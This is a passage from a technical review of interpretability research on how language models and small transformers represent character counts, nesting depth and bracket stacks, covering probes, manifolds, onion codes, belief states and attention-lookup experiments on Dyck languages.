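Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

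| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance of the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (range for the Gemma-3 family) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
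| GPT-2 | 12–20% (range for the GPT-2 family) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

In models where probes predicted the count accurately, the counts lay in order along smooth curves. Some sparse autoencoder features in Llama and Gemma-2 also responded to limited ranges of counts, as in Haiku.

The reproduction failed for GPT-2, where the probe was weak, the curve was messy, and the model rarely predicted the line breaks. The largest GPT-2 got 19.7% of the line breaks right, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 63.8%, so size doesn't explain the failure. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the training data. The reproduction also differed from the Haiku results in other details. The best layer was never one of the first two, and three directions were usually enough, with no clear twist in the next three.

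Being able to read the count with a linear probe did not guarantee that a model predicted line breaks well, either. The probe worked much better on Pythia-160m than on Gemma-3-4B, but every Gemma-3 model predicted far more of the line breaks. All these measurements are correlations, so they cannot show which models use the curve.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses such a manifold. Three directions at layer 5 accounted for 96.8% of the variance among the average activations, which formed a helix. Removing these directions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. This reproduces the main causal result in an open model.

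They then tried to improve the model by improving the helix. They fine-tuned it to bring its activations at layer 5 closer to a perfect helix, without ever training it on the correct line breaks. Before training, the model missed the right place by an average of 13.5 characters on lines up to 300 characters wide:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error in characters | Fit to an ideal helix (R²) |
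|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Trained on the line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Original with the helix coordinates of either trained model | 12.9 | not reported |

Training on the helix cut the error by almost half, which is hard to explain if the helix is unrelated to the task. But the last row is evidence against the model reading the count from the helix alone. Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model barely helped, so most of the improvement must come from changes outside those three dimensions. Training on the line breaks also gave the lowest error, with a helix only slightly cleaner than the original. Todd and colleagues recovered much of the improvement by copying other low-dimensional parts of the activations.

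The helix completes one turn in about 155 characters, which is close to the largest count the researchers measured, 150. The principal components of a smooth curve depend on how much of the curve is included, so the length of a turn may partly reflect the range of the data instead of a fixed period in the model.

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write sentences of a fixed length that end in a given word. They found a group of components that compares the current position with the goal length and estimates how much is left, using the same geometric pattern as Haiku's line breaking. The model also uses these components in other tasks, including some where it has to infer the goal length from context.

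### Curves from the statistics of language

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curve to the model's need to tell many counts apart in few dimensions. Another explanation starts from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, noticed that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so April and May are related in about the same way as September and October. They call this translation symmetry because shifting both months by the same amount barely changes how often they appear together.

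Their proof is about word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from how often words occur together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and $P_i$ the overall probability of word i. These models approximately learn the largest components of the matrix

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}.$$

If $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between i and j on a cycle, the components are sine and cosine waves. This is the same mathematics as in the toy example of ringing, except that the similarities come from text instead of from a need for resolution. For months whose association fades exponentially with distance, the wave with frequency $k_n = \pi n$ has amplitude

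$$a_n \propto \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}},$$

where the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ is the distance over which the association fades. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes. The first pair places the months on a circle, and the faster waves add ripples. For a sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, the waves don't complete whole cycles and the curve stays open. The predicted shapes match those in word embeddings and in large language models. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, had already proposed that the similarity between two activations reflects their distance along such a curve.

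The theory also explains why linear probes work so well on curves. A probe can approximate a straight line by adding up waves, and each added wave improves the approximation. If a sequence has two ends and its associations fade slowly, the first wave is close to half a cycle of a sine and alone explains about 98.5% of the variance in position, much as the horizontal coordinate did on the half circle of depths.

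The shape survives large changes to the data. When Karkada and colleagues removed all the statistics about months occurring together, the embeddings still placed the months in a circle. Many other words vary with the season, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and a handful of these words was enough to restore the order of the months.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained small networks to compress lists of which words occur in a text, and found that correlations between words cause their representations to form clusters and cycles. These shapes were more common with weight decay. In the ranking experiments that support the single-direction view, weight decay favoured a line instead, so its effect on shape seems to depend on the task and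 the data.

It is less clear that language statistics explain Haiku's character count. Unlike "April", "42 characters into the line" is not a word with its own statistics, so the model has to compute it from context. A similar symmetry might hold, since character 42 is much like character 43 for predicting what comes next, but the proof doesn't cover quantities computed this way.

### How far the evidence carries over to nesting

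A character count is much simpler than nesting depth, which goes both up and down. The count only increases until a line break resets it to zero, and the lines in these experiments are at most 300 characters wide.

The reset also makes the count easier to compute. Haiku's heads estimate it from the last line break and the tokens around it, which are usually close by. Depth has no similar reference point, because the tokens `()()()` can occur at any depth and the bracket that determines the depth may be thousands of tokens back. A model that tracks depth would need heads that add up the whole prefix, as the averaging counter does, or some other way to get information from distant tokens.

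Of the two reasons for a curve, resolution matters less for depth than matching does, because most text nests only a few levels deep and a handful of values fit easily on a line. A closing bracket leaves the depth one lower than its partner did, so a head that shifts a curve of depths by one level could line the two up, much as a boundary head lines up a count with a slightly greater width. The head would still have to pick the most recent match. If trained models do store depth on a curve, matching is the likelier reason. Bassi and Tomar have looked for such curves in open models in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*.

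A curve that represented depth perfectly would still not represent a stack, because prefixes such as `([` and `[(` have the same depth and would share a point on it. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must either store the types and order of the open brackets elsewhere or look them up in the text.

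## The view that a stack is packed into a nonlinear or distributed code

Nesting depth is a single number, but a model that stores the whole stack at one position has to fit the type and order of every open bracket into one residual vector.

### How much information a stack holds

With k bracket types there are $k^D$ possible stacks of depth D, so identifying one takes $D \log_2 k$ bits. A stack of ten open brackets drawn from 20 types takes about 43 bits.

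Hewitt and colleagues proved that a recurrent network cannot generate Dyck-(k,D) with less memory than this. If the memory consists of d numbers of p bits each, it must distinguish all the stacks, so $2^{dp} \ge k^D$ and

$$d \ge \frac{D \log_2 k}{p}.$$

They also built networks that come within a constant factor of the bound. Their LSTM has $3D\lceil\log_2 k\rceil - D$ units, which is 150 for 100,000 bracket types and a depth of three. A network with a separate unit for every state could need $10^{20}$ units.

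The LSTM's memory has D slots. An opening bracket goes into the first empty slot, a closing bracket erases the last full one, and only the last full slot reaches the output. Each bracket type is stored as a binary code followed by the same code with zeros and ones swapped. The dot product of two such encodings is the number of bits on which their binary codes agree, so a linear map can identify the type. The encoding is distributed, because several units together represent each type, but it is also linear, so a linear probe could read the bracket at every level of the stack.

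Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly this size for up to 128 bracket types and depths of three and five. After 20 million tokens, the error in closing brackets was below 0.01%, even on strings longer than those in training. For the larger languages, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks had not simply memorised them. But high accuracy doesn't show that the networks used slots.

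### A whole stack in one number

If precision is unlimited, a single number can hold the stack. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2019 construction by Samuel Korsky and Robert Berwick that divides a number by 2 for a push and multiplies it by 2 for a pop. A version with a factor of 4 is easier for a network to read. Let $s = 0$ for the empty stack, and let b be 0 for `(` and 1 for `[`. The two operations are

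$$\text{push: } s \to \frac{s}{4} + \frac{2b+1}{4}, \qquad \text{pop: } s \to 4s - (2b+1).$$

Pushing `(` gives 0.25, and pushing `[` on top of it gives 0.0625 + 0.75 = 0.8125. Popping `[` gives 3.25 − 3 = 0.25 again, and popping `(` gives 0.

If the top bracket is `(`, then s is at least 0.25 and less than 0.5. If it is `[`, then s is at least 0.75 and less than 1. The encoding uses 4 instead of 2 to keep a gap between these ranges. With a factor of 2, stacks with different tops can have arbitrarily close values.

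One direction in the residual stream could therefore hold the entire stack, but a linear probe would find only part of it. These are the four stacks of depth two:

| Stack, oldest first | s | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| `((` | 0.3125 | `(` | `(` |
| `[(` | 0.4375 | `(` | `[` |
| `([` | 0.8125 | `[` | `(` |
| `[[` | 0.9375 | `[` | `[` |

A threshold of 0.6 separates the top brackets perfectly. The bottom brackets alternate along the line, so any single threshold gets at least one of the four wrong. If all stacks of a given depth are equally common, the best linear probe is 75% accurate for the second bracket from the top, 62.5% for the third and 50.1% for the tenth, compared with 50% for guessing.

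This makes the code hard to detect. If a model stored no stack and looked up only the top bracket, the top bracket would also be readable, and decoding of the lower ones would also be near chance. An experimenter could tell the two apart by changing s from 0.8125 to 0.9375, which swaps the bottom bracket and leaves the top one unchanged, and checking whether the model later closes the bottom bracket differently.

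Each level uses two bits of precision, one for the type and one for the gap. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 levels. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, has 8, enough for only four. Noise is also a problem because two stacks of depth ten that differ only in their bottom bracket have values two millionths apart.

### Onion representations in recurrent networks

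Some trained networks store sequences by magnitude. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), a relative of the LSTM. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start marker, and had to repeat the tokens in order. Its only memory of the sequence was one state vector. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units repeated 95% to 100% of the sequences without error.

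The researchers first tested whether each position in the sequence had its own linear subspace. They learned how to rotate the state vector and divide the rotated coordinates among the positions. They then replaced the coordinates for some positions with those from another sequence and checked whether the output changed at exactly those positions. The test failed in the smaller networks, so they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens, which worked in medium-sized networks but not in the smallest.

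In the small networks, the gates that let in new tokens closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on. Each token therefore entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation. To test it, they learned one vector $E$ for each token and a scale $s_j$ for each position, then replaced the token at position j by setting

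$$h' = h + s_j \odot (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}}),$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The same token vectors serve every position, and only the scale changes. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Units in the GRU | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
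| Subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion intervention also works in large networks, whose representations are linear. Csordás and colleagues suggest that a decaying scale can imitate gates that close one after another. The evidence that small networks use onions therefore depends on the linear interventions failing there, as well as on the onion intervention succeeding.

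The network reads an onion from the outside in. The first token has the largest scale, so it dominates the output. The network receives that token back as its next input and subtracts it from the state, which leaves the second token dominant. In a toy version, each token has 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. Any factor below 0.5 keeps the current token larger than all later tokens combined.

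Ordinary probes miss this structure. In the 64-unit networks, a linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, and a nonlinear probe that predicted all the tokens at once recovered 4%. A probe that removed one token at a time recovered 97%. So if a standard nonlinear probe fails to recover a sequence, that is weak evidence that the sequence is absent.

Linear codes returned in larger networks, as the table shows, and in the 64-unit networks when feedback was removed. Without their own output as input while repeating the sequence, the networks couldn't peel off tokens, and those with 64 units stored pairs of neighbours in linear subspaces instead. The linear intervention for pairs then worked 95% of the time. The smallest network, with 48 units, struggled with the task without feedback. A linear code has to keep 270 combinations of nine positions and 30 tokens apart, which is a lot for 48 dimensions,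 whereas an onion needs only 30 token directions at different scales.

The number s from the previous section is a one-dimensional onion, except that each push shrinks the older brackets, so the newest one is the outermost layer, as a stack requires. Csordás and colleagues note that onions suit reading in forward or reverse order but not access to arbitrary positions. They experimented only on GRUs, but suspect that transformers could learn onions too.

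### How much room a linear code needs

If nonlinear codes save space, a model with many things to store might have to use them. Garg and colleagues calculated how large the saving is. Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most a are active at once, and the activation is the sum of the active features' vectors. With nonlinear decoding, a number of dimensions proportional to $a \log(m/a)$ is enough. If a linear probe has to recover every feature to within a fixed error, the required number d satisfies

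$$c_1\,\frac{a^2}{\log a}\,\log\frac{m}{a} \;\le\; d \;\le\; c_2\,a^2\log m,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the permitted error. (The lower bound also requires m to be large compared with $a^3$.) For 100,000 features with ten active at once, and leaving out the constants, nonlinear decoding takes about 90 dimensions and linear decoding between 400 and 1,150.

The square comes from interference, because a linear probe for one feature also responds slightly to the others. When $a$ features are active, these responses can add up, so each must stay below about $\varepsilon/a$ to keep the total below the permitted error $\varepsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions overlap by roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ must grow with $a^2$. Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement of directions can do much better, and that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe hardly helps.

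One can apply this to a stack by treating each combination of level and bracket type as a feature, which gives kD features, at most D of them active. Nonlinear decoding then takes dimensions proportional to $D \log k$, as is the information content of the stack, while linear decoding appears to require about D² under the linear bound.

But the quadratic requirement doesn't apply to a stack on its own, because the lower bound covers every possible combination of active features and a stack never has two types at the same level. If each level has its own slot, only one feature is active per slot. The upper bound with a = 1 then gives about log k dimensions per slot and $D \log k$ in total. Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM uses such a code. Apart from constant factors, a stack can therefore be linear without using more dimensions, although constants do matter in a network as small as 48 units. The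 quadratic requirement applies again when the stack shares the vector with many other features that combine freely.

These are also worst-case bounds, which correlations between features can relax. Prieto and colleagues found that related features can overlap and remain linearly readable because the interference between them helps. For example, the presence of "December" in a text contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". Random bracket strings don't benefit from this if their bracket types are independent, but program code might, since some kinds of brackets often occur inside others.

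### Belief states in transformers

The results on stack memory and onions concern recurrent networks. A separate line of work predicts the geometry of a transformer's activations from the source of its training data. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state. If η is the current belief, written as a row vector, and $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, the belief after seeing x is

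$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs about the current state form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the source's output and found the same fractal when they used linear regression to predict the beliefs from the 64-dimensional residual stream. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal disappeared.

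Another of their sources is closer to a stack, because different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. The stacks `((` and `[(` are like this, since both require `)` before any other closing bracket. The transformer distinguished such beliefs, but no single layer contained the full geometry, so the researchers had to join the activations from all layers to recover it. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

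None of these models learned brackets, but the theory predicts how a model would represent them. An observer knows the exact stack after any prefix, so each belief assigns probability 1 to one stack. For Dyck-(2,4), the 31 stacks would be the corners of a 30-dimensional simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, so a linear probe could read the bracket at any level. With one bracket type and a maximum depth of D, the D + 1 depths would span D dimensions, so they could not lie on a straight line if D is more than 1.

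Larger languages have too many stacks for a transformer to give each one its own dimension. Dyck-(20,10) has about ten trillion, but the transformers in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* have widths of only 16 to 64. They still choose the right closing bracket 98.2% to 100% of the time when the matching opening bracket is at least ten positions back.

### Splitting a state into parts

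A model can use fewer dimensions by tracking the parts of a state separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five small sources in parallel and merged their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so the five parts were not visible in the tokens. Beliefs about the combined state vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about the five parts need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, and each part had its own subspace, nearly orthogonal to the others.

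Representing the parts separately loses nothing if they evolve independently once the token is known. Shai and colleagues broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about different parts depend on one another. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions early in training, then expanded later if the corruption was strong enough to make the extra accuracy worthwhile.

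Shuffle-k fits this condition well if its source picks a bracket type at random for each token, because each token then changes only one counter. For six counters that go up to 8, tracking them separately takes 48 dimensions instead of 531,440. The levels of a Dyck-k stack don't fit the condition, because an opening bracket fills level 3 only if level 2 is full. However, the prefix determines the stack exactly, so no level is uncertain given the prefix. Storing the levels separately therefore loses no information, although updating them requires the depth. For Dyck-(20,10), this takes 200 dimensions, which is still more than the widest of those bracket models has.

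Parts that influence one another can also have separate subspaces. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on two simulated agents that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to the values the theory gives for the new belief, but this did not work for every pair of agents. Merging different outputs into the same token could break the separation and make the model use more dimensions.

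*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports similar geometry in open-source language models when a prompt contains the output of a hidden Markov model. Linear probes could read the belief state, and interventions on it changed the models' predictions. The hidden Markov models were simple, with no separate parts and no brackets.

All these codes are linear, even when the beliefs form a fractal. They support the idea that a state can spread over many dimensions, which would also let a model keep several readable copies of depth. However, they are evidence against the need for a nonlinear onion code.

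### Whether transformers pack stacks this way

No published experiment seems to show a trained transformer packing a stack's contents into a nonlinear code. Wen and colleagues prove by construction that weights exist that implement a distributed code, but they don't prove that training finds them.

The closest case is an experiment by Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They scattered the 20 brackets of a Dyck-1 string among random tokens and trained a small transformer to predict the sequence. Depth explained at most 42% of the variance in its activations at the bracket positions, while the full sequence of brackets so far explained 96% to 98%. A small nonlinear classifier, given a linear projection of the activations to two dimensions, identified with 98.6% accuracy which of the 35 possible seven-bracket prefixes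 had occurred.

This shows that a transformer can keep an ordered history in a readable form, but the history is not a stack. With one bracket type, a stack holds no information beyond its depth, and the model also kept brackets that had already closed, which a stack would discard. Keeping them was useful because the training strings came from a fixed list and the prefix helps to identify the string. Yan and colleagues did not intervene on the two dimensions, so the model may not use the history in that form.

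Transformers also have less need for a packed stack than recurrent networks do. A GRU that has read nine tokens has access to them only through its current state, whereas attention can retrieve an open bracket's type from the bracket's position.

Maintaining a packed stack would also be awkward. In a transformer, a layer can read only what earlier layers have written at other positions, so it can't push a bracket onto the finished stack from the previous token. Passing the stack from token to token would allow at most one update per layer. As with a count, each position would instead have to build the stack from the entire prefix. Building a packed stack would make more sense in a model whose attention covers only recent tokens, where the matching bracket may be too far back to look up.

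## The view that the stack stays in the text and attention looks it up

A transformer may not need to store a stack, because the open brackets are still in its context. To continue `([{}`, it only has to attend to `[`, the last bracket still open, and copy its type. After `]` closes that bracket, the model attends to `(`. It changes where it attends instead of pushing and popping a stored stack.

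The two-layer generator by Yao and colleagues leaves the stack in the text and uses attention to look it up. In their experiments, transformers reached high accuracy with less memory per token than LSTMs needed, as the paper's memory comparison predicts.

*How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) found the pattern in two-layer transformers with four heads per layer, trained to predict which brackets could legally come next. The second layer's attention was "virtually hard", with each position attending to a single token. This was usually the last open bracket, or a start symbol if none was open. The paper called a model's attention compatible with a stack if, after every closing bracket that left others open, at least one head attended most to the last open one. Compatibility was perfect at the lengths used in training.

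The same network trained without a start symbol was also close to perfect on Dyck-2 at those lengths, but its compatibility was almost zero. The network did much worse on longer strings. A model can therefore close brackets correctly without the lookup, at least on short strings, and attention maps alone don't show whether a model depends on it.

### Blocking the lookup

Aryan Sharma, Cutter Dawes and Shivam Raval tested this dependence in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Their models have two layers with one head each. They trained the base models on 10,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10), averaging 147 tokens. They also trained models of width 64 on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. Their main measure is long-distance accuracy, which counts only closing brackets whose opening bracket is at least ten positions back.

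In the base models of width 64, the second layer puts 98% to 99.7% of its attention on the true stack top, compared with about 1.3% under uniform attention. The first layer spreads its attention widely. This difference between the layers appears within the first 5,000 of 500,000 training steps.

The researchers blocked the lookup by setting the attention score for the stack top to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. This attention knockout lowered long-distance accuracy in the harder languages by an average of 96.7 percentage points. Blocking a random position instead lowered it by 1.4 points.

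| Language | Attention on the stack top | Accuracy before | Accuracy after knockout | Guessing among the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 0.986 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 0.983 | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 0.990 | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 0.983 | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

After the knockout, the models do about as well as guessing. If they also kept a usable copy of the stack elsewhere, one would expect them to do better.

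This doesn't quite prove that no copy exists. Attention weights add up to 1, so the blocked head attends to other tokens and probably delivers the wrong bracket type, which could override a weaker copy. The comparison with a random position shows that blocking a position does little harm in itself, but it is a less demanding test than it looks, because a random position usually gets almost no attention anyway.

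Sharma and colleagues then used activation patching to find where in the network the bracket type arrives. They took a correct string and changed the type of one opening bracket, keeping only cases where this made the model predict the wrong closing bracket. They ran the model on the changed string, replacing one vector in the network with the corresponding vector from the original string. If this restored the original prediction, the inserted vector contained the information needed for that prediction.

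At the position where the model predicts the closing bracket, replacing the vector before the second layer's attention never restored the original prediction, while replacing it after that attention always did. Sharma and colleagues point out that the second result is guaranteed, because everything the model computes at that position from then on depends only on the replaced vector. The first result is informative because if the first layer had already packed the stack into this vector, the original vector would have contained the original bracket type. Either the model has no such copy of the stack, or the copy has too little influence to override the bracket that attention retrieves.

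When some models were retrained from different random starting weights, the second-layer lookup reappeared in most runs, but one model reached similar accuracy with a specialised attention pattern in the first layer instead. First-layer queries and keys contain only token types and positions, so attention there can't use a depth computed earlier. How that model solves the task is an open question.

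### The same test on subject–verb agreement

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with simple English sentences. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases with distracting nouns, and a marker where the verb should go. After "the keys to the cabinet near the doors", for example, the verb has to agree with "keys". The model, again with two layers and one head per layer, chose the right verb form 99.2% to 99.4% of the time, however many distracting nouns there were.

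In three of the four training runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb marker to the subject reduced accuracy by about 50 points, to the level of guessing between singular and plural. In the fourth run, the model retrieved some of the information through the first layer, and accuracy dropped sharply only when the researchers blocked both layers. Activation patching again located the retrieval in the second layer's attention.

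The test shows that the model looks up the subject, but is weak evidence about nesting. Each sentence has only one subject, and prepositional phrases normally follow the noun they describe. If the template keeps this order, the model can attend to the first noun without tracking any structure.

### Depth as the address of a bracket

A linear probe could also read depth in the bracket models. It explained 44% of the variance in depth in the base model and 71% to 89% in the harder languages. A linear classifier identified the type of the stack top almost perfectly. Distance in the tree of brackets was much harder to read. The probe's estimates correlated with the true distances at 0.35, but their errors were larger than if it had always guessed the average.

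When Sharma and colleagues removed the depth directions from the residual stream in the harder languages, accuracy didn't change. For distance, they compared the directions their probe had found with the same number of random directions in the base model of width 64:

| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
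| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

Random directions probably do more damage than the distance directions because they overlap with whatever encodes the retrieved bracket type. The distance directions don't seem to overlap with it, at least until there are many of them.

Depth may still matter for finding the right bracket, despite these results. The probes read the residual stream after the second layer, when the lookup is over, so removing depth there can't disturb the lookup. Long-distance accuracy also depends only on choosing the right closing bracket, so it wouldn't fall if the model lost track of whether another bracket may open. Even without these problems, *Refit the Probe* argues, a near-zero drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model can do without depth.

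Sharma and colleagues also tested the lookup itself. They translated the directions found by their probes into the space of the second layer's queries and keys, removed them there, and recomputed the attention weights. The weight on the stack top fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Removing them from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. Keeping only these directions also impaired the lookup, so they are not enough to direct it alone.

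This suggests that the model uses depth to find a bracket whose type is still stored at its original position. Depth would then work like an address for looking up the type. However, the researchers don't report the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, and removing eight random directions from the residual stream already did a lot of damage. The experiment also doesn't separate depth from distance.

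Friedman and colleagues' observations support the address interpretation. Their model also has two layers with one head each, and they trained it on the same language, Dyck-(20,10). Its second-layer queries and keys vary in direction with depth and in length with position, so a head that matches directions and gives more weight to longer keys would attend to the latest bracket at the right depth. When they grouped the queries and keys into clusters, most query clusters contained a narrow range of depths, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth.

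Reducing the queries and keys to four dimensions left almost all predictions unchanged on strings with familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the reduced model's predictions often differed from those of the original, which handled these structures almost perfectly. Four dimensions are therefore enough for attention to locate the bracket it needs roughly, but the full model locates it more precisely.

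The model's mistakes also fit this account. Friedman and colleagues tested it on strings nested more deeply than those in training. When it chose the wrong closing bracket at one of the shallower depths, it had often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. A separate component of the queries and keys distinguishes odd depths from even ones, which may be why errors of one level were less common. The model could get this component with almost no computation, because every bracket changes the depth by one, so depth and position are always both odd or both even.

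### Why attention need not look like a stack

Wen and colleagues object to inferring a transformer's algorithm from its individual parts, such as one layer's attention pattern. They prove that transformers with very different attention patterns can all predict bounded Dyck languages perfectly.

Their main theorem is about two-layer models whose first layer outputs each bracket's type and depth but not its position. Such a model can't reliably look up the last open bracket. After `[]([]`, for example, the depth is 1, and the closed `[` at the start and the open `(` are both at that depth. A head that matches depths gives both the same weight, because its input doesn't show which came later. The model has to make the closed pair's contributions cancel instead.

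Let $s(q,x)$ be the score that a query $q$ gives to a bracket $x$, and let $v_x$ be the bracket's value vector. Before the softmax divides by the total, a closed pair `[]` at some depth contributes

$$c(q) = e^{s(q,\,[)}\,v_{[} \;+\; e^{s(q,\,])}\,v_{]}$$

to the output of the attention head.

Now insert more and more copies of this pair into the string at the same depth. The stack at the end stays the same, so the prediction should too. But if $c(q)$ isn't zero, the copies add up and eventually dominate the output. Layer normalisation keeps only the direction of the output, which gets closer and closer to the direction of $c(q)$, whatever brackets are still open. The model then can't choose the right closing bracket. So $c(q)$ must be zero, which means

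$$v_{]} = -\,e^{\,s(q,\,[)\,-\,s(q,\,])}\;v_{[}.$$

The value vectors don't depend on the query, so the difference between the two scores must be the same for every query at a closing bracket (the balance condition). Queries at opening brackets don't need to satisfy this condition, because the last token is then the stack top. A second theorem shows that the condition holds approximately for nearly perfect models.

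The condition only compares each opening bracket with its partner, so it leaves a lot of freedom. It doesn't require the stack top to get more attention than any other bracket. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, there are eight combinations of type and depth for opening brackets and eight for closing ones. Each of the eight kinds of closing bracket, used as a query, has a score for each of the 16 kinds of bracket, for a total of 128 scores. If the vectors are wide enough, 72 of these can vary freely, counting the 64 scores for opening brackets and one score difference for each of the eight kinds of pair. Uniform attention satisfies the condition, and so do patterns that look almost random.

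The lookup by Yao and colleagues doesn't satisfy this condition. For example, an opening bracket at depth 2 has a partner that brings the depth back to 1. A query at depth 2 matches the opening bracket's depth and a query at depth 1 matches its partner's, so the difference between the two brackets' scores depends on the query. The lookup still works because it also uses positions to ignore closed pairs, so those pairs don't have to cancel.

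### Different solutions in trained models

Training also leads to different solutions. Wen and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(2,4) from 40 random initialisations. Many of the accurate models had attention patterns that looked nothing like a stack, and the patterns varied greatly from run to run. On their measure of variation, identical patterns would score 0 and random patterns scored 2.85. The trained models averaged 2.20 in one setup and 2.27 in another.

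They also trained models to give the same predictions when a balanced string is added at the start, since this shouldn't affect what comes next. The training brought the models closer to the balance condition and helped them on longer strings. The condition therefore has some practical use, even though it doesn't lead to a recognisable attention pattern.

Another theorem concerns pruning a network, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Wen and colleagues show that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can very likely be pruned into a good approximation of any smaller transformer. They can also choose the pruning so that two models that compute different functions share one weight matrix. Someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell which function the model computes. The proof covers only what pruning can produce, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training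 produces such pairs.

This is a good reason not to rely on attention maps. Sharma and colleagues reported that 98% of the attention goes to the stack top, but they also blocked that attention in the running model and measured its predictions, so their result takes the rest of the network into account. Without that experiment, the balance theorem would be a serious objection. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict research on whole circuits, meaning groups of components that work together. Their models show that a transformer can predict brackets without a visible lookup, but not that the models Sharma and colleagues tested could do so.

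The objection limits how far the result generalises. Sharma and colleagues tested only a few models with one head per layer, and one of these learned a different solution. The training languages may also matter. Dyck-(2,4) has so few possible stacks that a feed-forward layer can easily decode a sum over the open brackets. Dyck-(20,10) has far more, so retrieving one bracket is probably easier to learn.

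### When attention patterns and interventions disagree

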